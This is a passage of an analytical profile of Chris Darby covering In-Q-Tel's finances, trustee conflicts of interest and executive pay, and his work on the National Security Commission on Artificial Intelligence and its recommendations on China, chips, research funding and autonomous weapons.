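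Much of the rise in assets came from investment gains. In the year to March 2021 In-Q-Tel reported $202 million under "program services", a line that had been zero for the previous ten years. The same line was negative in the year to March 2024, so it probably records gains and losses on shares rather than fees.

By March 2023 In-Q-Tel had net assets of $931 million, equal to about seven and a half years of contributions at that year's rate. A taxpayer could reasonably ask why it needed another $100 million a year. This may be partly because shares in start-ups are hard to sell and may turn out to be worth little, but ProPublica's summary does not separate such shares from cash.

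In-Q-Tel also took on more customers. According to IQT's *Our milestones*, the FBI and the agencies responsible for mapping and military intelligence had joined the CIA as partners before Darby arrived. The Transportation Security Administration followed in 2008, the National Security Agency and the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs spy satellites) in 2009, the Department of Homeland Security in 2010 and US Cyber Command in 2019.

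In 2012 In-Q-Tel opened its own laboratory, Lab41, to explore what machine learning could do for national security. Lab41 later became part of a larger group, IQT Labs. In 2016 In-Q-Tel, the chip maker Nvidia and the satellite imagery company Radiant Solutions launched SpaceNet, which gave researchers free labelled satellite images for training image-recognition software. In 2020 In-Q-Tel started IQT Emerge to help develop technology at an earlier stage, which was one of the gaps Darby described to Congress that year.

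In November 2018, In-Q-Tel announced offices in London and Sydney and put Peter Tague, a former Citi banker, in charge of them (IQT, 2018). Bowsher said in an interview published in December 2023 that In-Q-Tel needed a presence abroad to understand where technology was going, and that it had formed a partnership with the American, British and Australian governments (IQT, 2023). Offices in Singapore and Munich opened in 2023, the year Darby left.

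All of this happened while Darby was in charge, but few of the decisions are recorded as his. The clearest is hiring Bowsher to run the investment side. They already knew each other through Sarvega, whose board Bowsher had joined in 2003. In its June announcement of Darby's departure, IQT (2023) dates the hiring to 2007, though its list of milestones has Bowsher arriving in 2006. Bowsher later introduced the cold-calling system. Dan Geer, formerly of @stake, became In-Q-Tel's chief information security officer in 2008, but it is unclear whether Darby recruited him.

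The June announcement also credits Darby with the "architectural view" of investing, which started from the agencies' needs. The announcement is a farewell tribute, but the milestones date the same change to 2006, when he arrived. If the unnamed source who spoke to Buyouts was right that nobody at In-Q-Tel could agree on its purpose, putting the agencies' needs first would have helped settle the argument. This change may be the most important thing he did there, though only In-Q-Tel's own accounts describe it.

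### Trustees with a stake

The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2016 that nearly half of In-Q-Tel's 12 trustees had a financial connection with a company In-Q-Tel had funded. The newspaper counted at least 17 investments in businesses linked to a trustee. In three cases, the trustee sat on the company's board.

The most direct case was Forterra Systems, a virtual reality company that was short of money. Charles Boyd, a retired Air Force general, joined the boards of both Forterra and In-Q-Tel in 2006. He recommended that In-Q-Tel invest in Forterra but took no part in the decision, and In-Q-Tel invested in 2007. Forterra won some government contracts but found few commercial customers, and it closed in 2010 after selling itself off in pieces. In-Q-Tel and the other investors lost heavily. Boyd's stock options were worth nothing, and he said the company paid him only $5,000, as it was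 closing.

Other connections were less direct. Peter Barris was an In-Q-Tel trustee and a partner at New Enterprise Associates, a large venture firm. In 2010 In-Q-Tel invested in Cleversafe, a data storage company in which his firm already held a stake. Barris did not recommend the deal or vote on it. His firm later raised its stake to 25 percent, he joined Cleversafe's board, and in 2015 the company sold for $1.3 billion. He told the Journal that In-Q-Tel had arguably benefited from his firm, rather than the reverse. He also said that at least three times he had suggested companies with ties to his firm and In-Q-Tel had not invested.

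In-Q-Tel replied that it needed people who knew the industry to find good technology, and that some of its trustees were so involved in the industry that ties were hard to avoid. Its rules let trustees recommend companies in which they had an interest, as long as they disclosed the interest to In-Q-Tel and the CIA and stayed out of the review and the vote. In-Q-Tel said Forterra was the only company it had funded on the recommendation of a trustee who sat on that company's board. A CIA spokesman called the policies "rigorous" and said they had worked well.

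The headline finding makes the problem look bigger than it was, because "connection" covered cases in which a trustee's employer and In-Q-Tel had merely invested in the same company. The Journal reported no case of a trustee voting on a company in which he or she had an interest. But even a trustee who is recused from the decision can gain, because In-Q-Tel's investment of public money tends to bring in other investors and can raise the value of the trustee's shares or options. A ban on trustees recommending their own companies would have affected In-Q-Tel very little, because by its own account such recommendations had led to a deal only once.

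Darby was a trustee as well as chief executive. In-Q-Tel invested in Forterra and Cleversafe while he ran it, but he was not solely responsible for the board's conduct.

### Pay, staff profits and outside posts

In-Q-Tel's staff could also make money from its investments through a fund that let them invest alongside it. Private venture firms normally give their partners a share of the profits, so a non-profit that hires from the same pool has some reason to offer something similar. Such a fund creates a risk that staff will favour companies likely to make money over companies that an agency needs. It is unclear how long the fund operated under Darby or whether he took part.

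The Journal put Darby's pay at roughly $2 million a year in 2016, and Dugan reported more than $2 million from the filing for the year to March 2020. ProPublica lists $1.7 million plus almost $570,000 in "other" compensation from that filing, $4.2 million from the next one, and $5 million from the filing for the year he left.

Deferred pay explains the jump to $4.2 million better than investment gains do, although the jump came in In-Q-Tel's best year for gains. The "other" column was high in the years before each jump and dropped when the jump came, as it would if In-Q-Tel had set money aside and then paid it out. The $5 million also came in a year when In-Q-Tel ran a loss. Sue Gordon, the former CIA officer who helped set up In-Q-Tel, defended its chief executive's $2 million salary by saying that the head of the defence contractor Northrop Grumman earned far more. That is true, but Northrop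 sells weapons for profit, and few heads of non-profits of In-Q-Tel's size earn as much as Darby did.

Darby also held outside posts, including non-executive chairman of Endgame, a cybersecurity company, in 2016. In-Q-Tel had not invested in Endgame, but some of Endgame's competitors sought funding from In-Q-Tel. Darby told the Journal that he took no part in reviewing those requests and that his Endgame stock options were "de minimis" compared with his salary. People familiar with the arrangement said the CIA had approved it. His recusal still left a problem, because the people who judged Endgame's competitors worked for him.

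The evidence for two later posts is thinner. The financial data site Zonebourse lists Darby as founder and chairman of Chain Bridge I from 2021 to 2024. Chain Bridge I was a blank-cheque company, which raises money from investors before looking for a private business to merge with. Zonebourse also lists him as a director of National Resilience, a maker of vaccines and other biological drugs, from 2020. The profile listed that post as current, but it was out of date because it still had him running In-Q-Tel. If the dates are right, he spent more than two years in charge of both the publicly funded In-Q-Tel and a private company looking for a business to buy. There is no record of whether the CIA reviewed that arrangement, as it had reviewed Endgame.

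### Succession and Cerberus

Darby told In-Q-Tel's annual meeting of chief executives in May 2023 that he would step down in September. He said he and the board had been working on the succession for three years, and Bowsher had become president in 2021. According to the tax filing, Darby's time as chief executive ended on 8 September. He was to stay on as a trustee.

In-Q-Tel later said Darby had retired, but he joined Cerberus Capital Management, a New York investment firm, before the end of the year. Cerberus gives his title as Global Head of Venture Investments. If he remained an In-Q-Tel trustee after that, his position was much like that of Barris, a trustee whose main job was investing in start-ups for another firm.

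Cerberus's biography of Darby does not name any of the companies he has backed there. In December 2025 the firm hired Nathaniel Fick, a former US ambassador for cyberspace, as chief strategy officer for equities, to expand its investments tied to national and economic security. Bloomberg Government's *Cerberus Taps Former Cyberspace Ambassador to Boost Defense Bets* (2025) reported that he would work closely with Darby to find new opportunities. The two had very likely worked together before, since Fick, according to the Milken Institute's *Nathaniel Fick*, was chief executive of Endgame when the software company Elastic bought it in 2019.

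## The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2019 to 2021

While he ran In-Q-Tel, Darby served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Congress created the commission in its defence authorisation act for 2019 to find ways of advancing AI to meet American security and defence needs. The organisational papers in NSCAI (2020) list ten subjects that the law required the commission to review, including competitiveness, research funding, foreign investment, recruitment, ethics and the risk that military AI could make a conflict escalate. The commission could only advise, so its influence depended on Congress and the president.

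### Members and their interests

The law let the Pentagon fill two of the commission's 15 seats, the Commerce Department one and congressional leaders the other 12. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, first appointed a fellow senator, Martin Heinrich. The Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve, and Warner appointed Darby instead, according to Inside Defense. Darby was a late substitute. The deadline for appointments was 13 November 2018, and a staff collection of members' biographies from 17 December does not include him.

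Gilman Louie, In-Q-Tel's first chief executive, was also a member. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross nominated him, so the two men arrived by separate routes.

Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration together filled nine of the commission's 15 seats. The Washington Times (2019) nevertheless presented the commission as led by Democrats. The commission's chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, was a major donor to Barack Obama, though a Republican committee chairman had chosen him. Its vice chair, Robert Work, had been Obama's deputy defence secretary.

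The members' business interests were a more serious problem. Safra Catz ran Oracle and Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, and the two companies were fighting in court over a large Pentagon cloud contract when Catz and Jassy joined the commission. Two other members worked for Google and Microsoft. All four companies stood to gain if the government bought more commercial AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, found that Schmidt's ethics disclosure was 38 pages long, when such forms rarely exceed a dozen. EPIC also drew attention to his role in Rebellion Defense, a start-up that sold AI to the Defense Department.

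Darby's position was different, because In-Q-Tel has no shareholders. But it got most of its money from the government, and it would benefit if the commission favoured more public investment in start-ups. Congress could hardly have got expert advice on commercial AI without appointing people from the industry. In-Q-Tel had used the same argument to defend its choice of trustees. Outsiders could have judged the commission's advice better if they had been able to see how the members reached it.

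### Closed meetings and the courts

The commission held its first meeting in private on 11 March 2019. It later withheld the minutes in full, arguing in its *Vaughn Index* (2020), a list of withheld documents, that releasing them would discourage frank discussion. By November 2019 it had received almost 200 closed briefings.

EPIC sued in September 2019 after the commission and the Pentagon failed to answer its requests for records. The case concerned the Freedom of Information Act, which requires agencies to release records on request, and the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings and open them to the public. In December Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The commission then argued that it could not be subject to both laws, but in June 2020 he ruled that it was, calling the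 two sets of duties "complementary, not conflicting".

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) held its first public meeting on 20 July 2020, 16 months after it began work. The preface to its *Final Report* cites five public sessions, totalling about 15 hours, as evidence of the commission's commitment to transparency, although a court had ordered it to open its meetings. The commission did post more than 700 pages of drafts for public comment.

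The lawsuit produced some evidence of what individual commissioners did. The commission had five working groups in 2019. NSCAI's *Working Group on Maintaining Global Leadership in AI Research* (2020) summarizes three 2019 meetings, one each for the groups on research, national security applications and the workforce. Ten commissioners attended at least one of these meetings. Darby, Louie, Work and two others attended none.

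The interim report of November 2019 covered those three subjects, as well as protecting American technological advantages and cooperating with other countries. The other two groups probably dealt with these last two subjects. Darby may well have sat on one of them, and the one on protecting technological advantages would have suited him better. This is only a guess, because the summaries record who attended each meeting but not who belonged to each group.

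The commission streamed its public sessions and archived the recordings. Its written reports give positions that all 15 members agreed on, so they do not show which recommendations Darby pressed for.

### The commission's recommendations

The final report was due in October 2020, but Congress gave the commission more time. Meanwhile, the commission issued recommendations in batches so that Congress could act on them sooner. In July 2020 it approved 35 at once, according to Defense Daily's *National Security Commission Approves Latest AI Recommendations*. The members unanimously approved the final report and submitted it on 1 March 2021. The 756-page report opened with the message that the government was not organised or resourced to win the technology competition, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition* (2021) explained. The commission wanted the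 country to be "AI-ready by 2025".

The commission recommended that the intelligence agencies use AI throughout their work, from collecting information to analysing it. It also backed a chief technology officer for the whole intelligence community, according to Defense Daily's *AI Commission Adopts Recommendations To Strengthen Roles Of DoD, Intelligence CTOs*. In-Q-Tel already served many of these agencies separately, and a single official with authority over technology could in principle have helped a product that worked in one agency spread to the others.

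The commission's advice on buying technology was also close to Darby's work. Its interim report found that long approval processes led Pentagon researchers to choose older hardware and software because they could get it sooner, according to C4ISRNET's *5 concerns the US must tackle to compete in AI* (2019). The working group on applications, which Catz chaired, blamed purchasing rules written for equipment that the military develops over years and tests in stages before use. AI software needs rapid, repeated rounds of buying, testing and improvement. The group also concluded that small successful projects did not produce wider change. In-Q-Tel's companies had faced the same difficulty when a good pilot did not lead to an order.

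The commission asked Congress to double non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. It called an investment of $40 billion a "modest down payment", according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, and expected federal spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions.

Its research group had found evidence of a funding shortage. In 2018 the National Science Foundation funded $165 million of highly rated proposals, apparently in computer science, and left another $190 million unfunded. This is a good argument for more money, but not for $32 billion a year, about 170 times the value of the unfunded proposals. Other agencies also fund AI research, and larger budgets attract more applications. But researchers take years to train, and if funding grows faster than their numbers, it may mostly raise salaries.

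### China, weapons and the arms race charge

The commission treated AI as a contest with China. It wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead in advanced chips and to have several domestic sources of them. Its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) refers to speeding up efforts "to win the AI competition".

Campaigners against autonomous weapons thought this was dangerous. MuckRock's *The U.S. needs to "get AI right"* quoted Clare Conboy of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, who said the interim report had "enough alarming content" to show where the commission was heading. The argument behind the arms race charge is that such talk can start a race, because each country treats the other's spending as a reason to hurry. When countries hurry, testing is one of the easiest things to cut.

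The commissioners who studied military applications believed the race had already started, because China and Russia had both concluded that mastering AI would bring great strategic advantages. That is a reasonable answer to the claim that the commission caused the rivalry, but it does not address the pressure to hurry evident in their own summary. They called reliable AI "an operational necessity" and wanted a more "risk tolerant" approach, in which the military could adopt a system once it responded faster than a human and just as accurately, provided it was reliable and safe enough. Matching human accuracy may not be enough for a weapon, because a fast system can make many mistakes before anyone can stop it.

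The final report had a chapter on "justified confidence", meaning enough evidence from testing to rely on a system for a particular use. According to EPIC, the commission recommended risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems, a stronger role for the government's privacy and civil liberties board, and a task force to propose legal limits on AI.

The commission declined to support a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued that properly designed and tested ones could be lawful if a human commander or operator had authorised their use. It wanted a firmer rule for nuclear weapons, that only humans may authorise their use, and the same commitment from Russia and China.

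EPIC objected that the commission had proposed no binding limits for Congress to enact and that it "cannot simply kick the can down the road". This criticism is fair, because the commission drafted legislation for many of its other proposals but left the limits on AI to a future task force.

### Darby's own argument

Darby discussed which technologies the country should pay for, and how, in his congressional testimony of February 2020 and in an essay he published a year later. He did not discuss autonomous weapons or the testing of AI in either.

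In 2001 Darby had seen no distinction between corporate and national security, and in his testimony he applied much the same idea to competition between countries. He said a "battle for technical supremacy" would largely decide which powers came out ahead over the next 50 years. He named Digital Equipment and Nortel, two of his former employers, among the great companies that had lost their place. He thought China planned in layers, first selling a country a 5G mobile network and then the mobile payments and surveillance services that run on it, which are easier to sell once the network is in place.

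He mainly asked for a national technology strategy that government and industry would write together. He also wanted money for training people and for the chips that AI depends on. He said little about AI itself, but remarked that almost every start-up mentioned it in its pitch, so investors learned little from the mention.

Darby and Sewall (2021), in *The Innovation Wars*, developed this into a full argument for the March/April issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Sarah Sewall was In-Q-Tel's executive vice president for policy. The essay appeared shortly before the commission's final report, and its reasoning runs as follows:

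1. During the Cold War the government paid for research without requiring a particular use, and companies turned some of the results into products such as touch screens and satellite navigation. Federal research spending then fell from 1.86 percent of national income in 1964 to 0.83 percent in 1994.
2. Companies' own research spending grew, but they mostly used it to improve existing products. Venture capitalists did not fill the gap, because they want large returns within ten years. One American firm did very well from the Finnish maker of the game Angry Birds, which did nothing for American security.
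3. China's share of world technology spending rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to more than 23 percent in 2020. The state also supported its companies directly. Huawei, which makes 5G equipment, received about $75 billion in tax breaks, loans and other help.
4. Countries that buy Chinese networks, payment systems or medical technology give Beijing data and influence, so China can gain power without fighting. Washington notices the military uses of technology and tends to overlook the civilian ones.

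Darby and Sewall regarded more research money, looser visa rules, more training and closer alliances as conventional wisdom. They thought the deeper problem was that the government did not know which technologies mattered most and had no policy for developing them. The commission's proposals included more research money, more training and closer alliances. Darby could support these and still think they were not enough, but the essay shows that his priorities differed from the commission's.

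The essay proposed that experts first compare technologies and markets around the world so that officials could choose a short list of priorities. The likely long-term priorities were chips and biotechnology. The government would then share research facilities with universities and companies, and open up large datasets with privacy protections.

It would also invest in companies through two kinds of fund. One, modelled on In-Q-Tel, would put $100 million to $500 million a year into young companies. The other would put $1 billion to $5 billion a year into companies that were ready to expand but could not find investors willing to put in large sums. Private investors could join in, and taxpayers would share in any profits, unlike with government grants.

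### Objections to the essay

The figures for federal research exaggerate the decline. In 1964 the United States was near the peak of its spending on the moon race, so almost any later year would look low by comparison. Spending had also already fallen to 0.83 percent by 1994, and American companies went on to lead the world in software and the internet. The country's universities and capital markets are hard for a rival to copy. Darby and Sewall could reply that those strengths help least in fields such as chips, where investors want quicker returns.

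A more difficult objection is that officials may choose badly. Investors sometimes avoid a company because it is a poor business, and a public fund may be pressed to support firms in the right congressional districts or to keep failing ones alive. The essay proposes using independent non-profits and bringing in private investors, whose willingness to risk their own money is a useful check on officials' choices.

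This has worked fairly well for In-Q-Tel, but In-Q-Tel makes small investments and usually has an agency that wants the product. A fund for large companies would have neither protection. It might also be too small for chips, since one advanced factory can cost more than $10 billion.

Both authors worked for In-Q-Tel and so had an interest in the model they wanted to expand, but few people knew it better. They proposed a fund for young companies that could have been up to five times as large as In-Q-Tel's yearly funding from taxpayers. They cited early successes such as Keyhole, whose software became Google Earth, but did not discuss In-Q-Tel's failures. The idea found outside support. Aspen Institute (2022) suggested scaling up the In-Q-Tel model, and Louie co-founded America's Frontier Fund, a non-profit that invests in emerging technologies.

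### What had happened by late 2026

Congress put some of the commission's early recommendations into the defence authorisation act for 2021, before the final report came out. The commission then spent its last months helping Congress and the administration carry out the rest, and closed in October 2021.

The proposals on chips had the most success. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided more than $50 billion, mostly for building factories in the United States. Darby had asked for legislation on chips in 2020, but so had the industry and many members of Congress, so his share of the credit can't be measured. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, another of his former employers, largely by converting grants into shares. Taxpayers will therefore share in any gains, as he and Sewall had wanted, but the government owns the shares directly, without an independent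 fund to limit politicians' influence.

The research funding target of $32 billion a year fared worse. In May 2024, the Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* still urged Congress to reach it "as soon as possible" and asked for emergency funding to close the gap. There is no sign that Congress has reached it since.

The commission got part of what it wanted on nuclear weapons in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them.

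In 2020, Darby called 5G "still 'winnable'". But according to Foreign Affairs' *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (2026), China is now far ahead in making and deploying wireless equipment, as well as batteries, electric vehicles and humanoid robots. This supports the warning about civilian technology in Darby's essay.

AI has also outgrown the commission's safeguards, which mainly concerned systems that the government would use. By August 2026 the administration had completed a voluntary framework for reviewing companies' most advanced models before release, according to an official cited in Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). The non-profit asked four agencies for the text on 7 August and sued on 1 September, arguing in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the government had drafted the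 framework and was applying it in secret, under unknown legal authority. EPIC had made a similar complaint about the commission seven years earlier.
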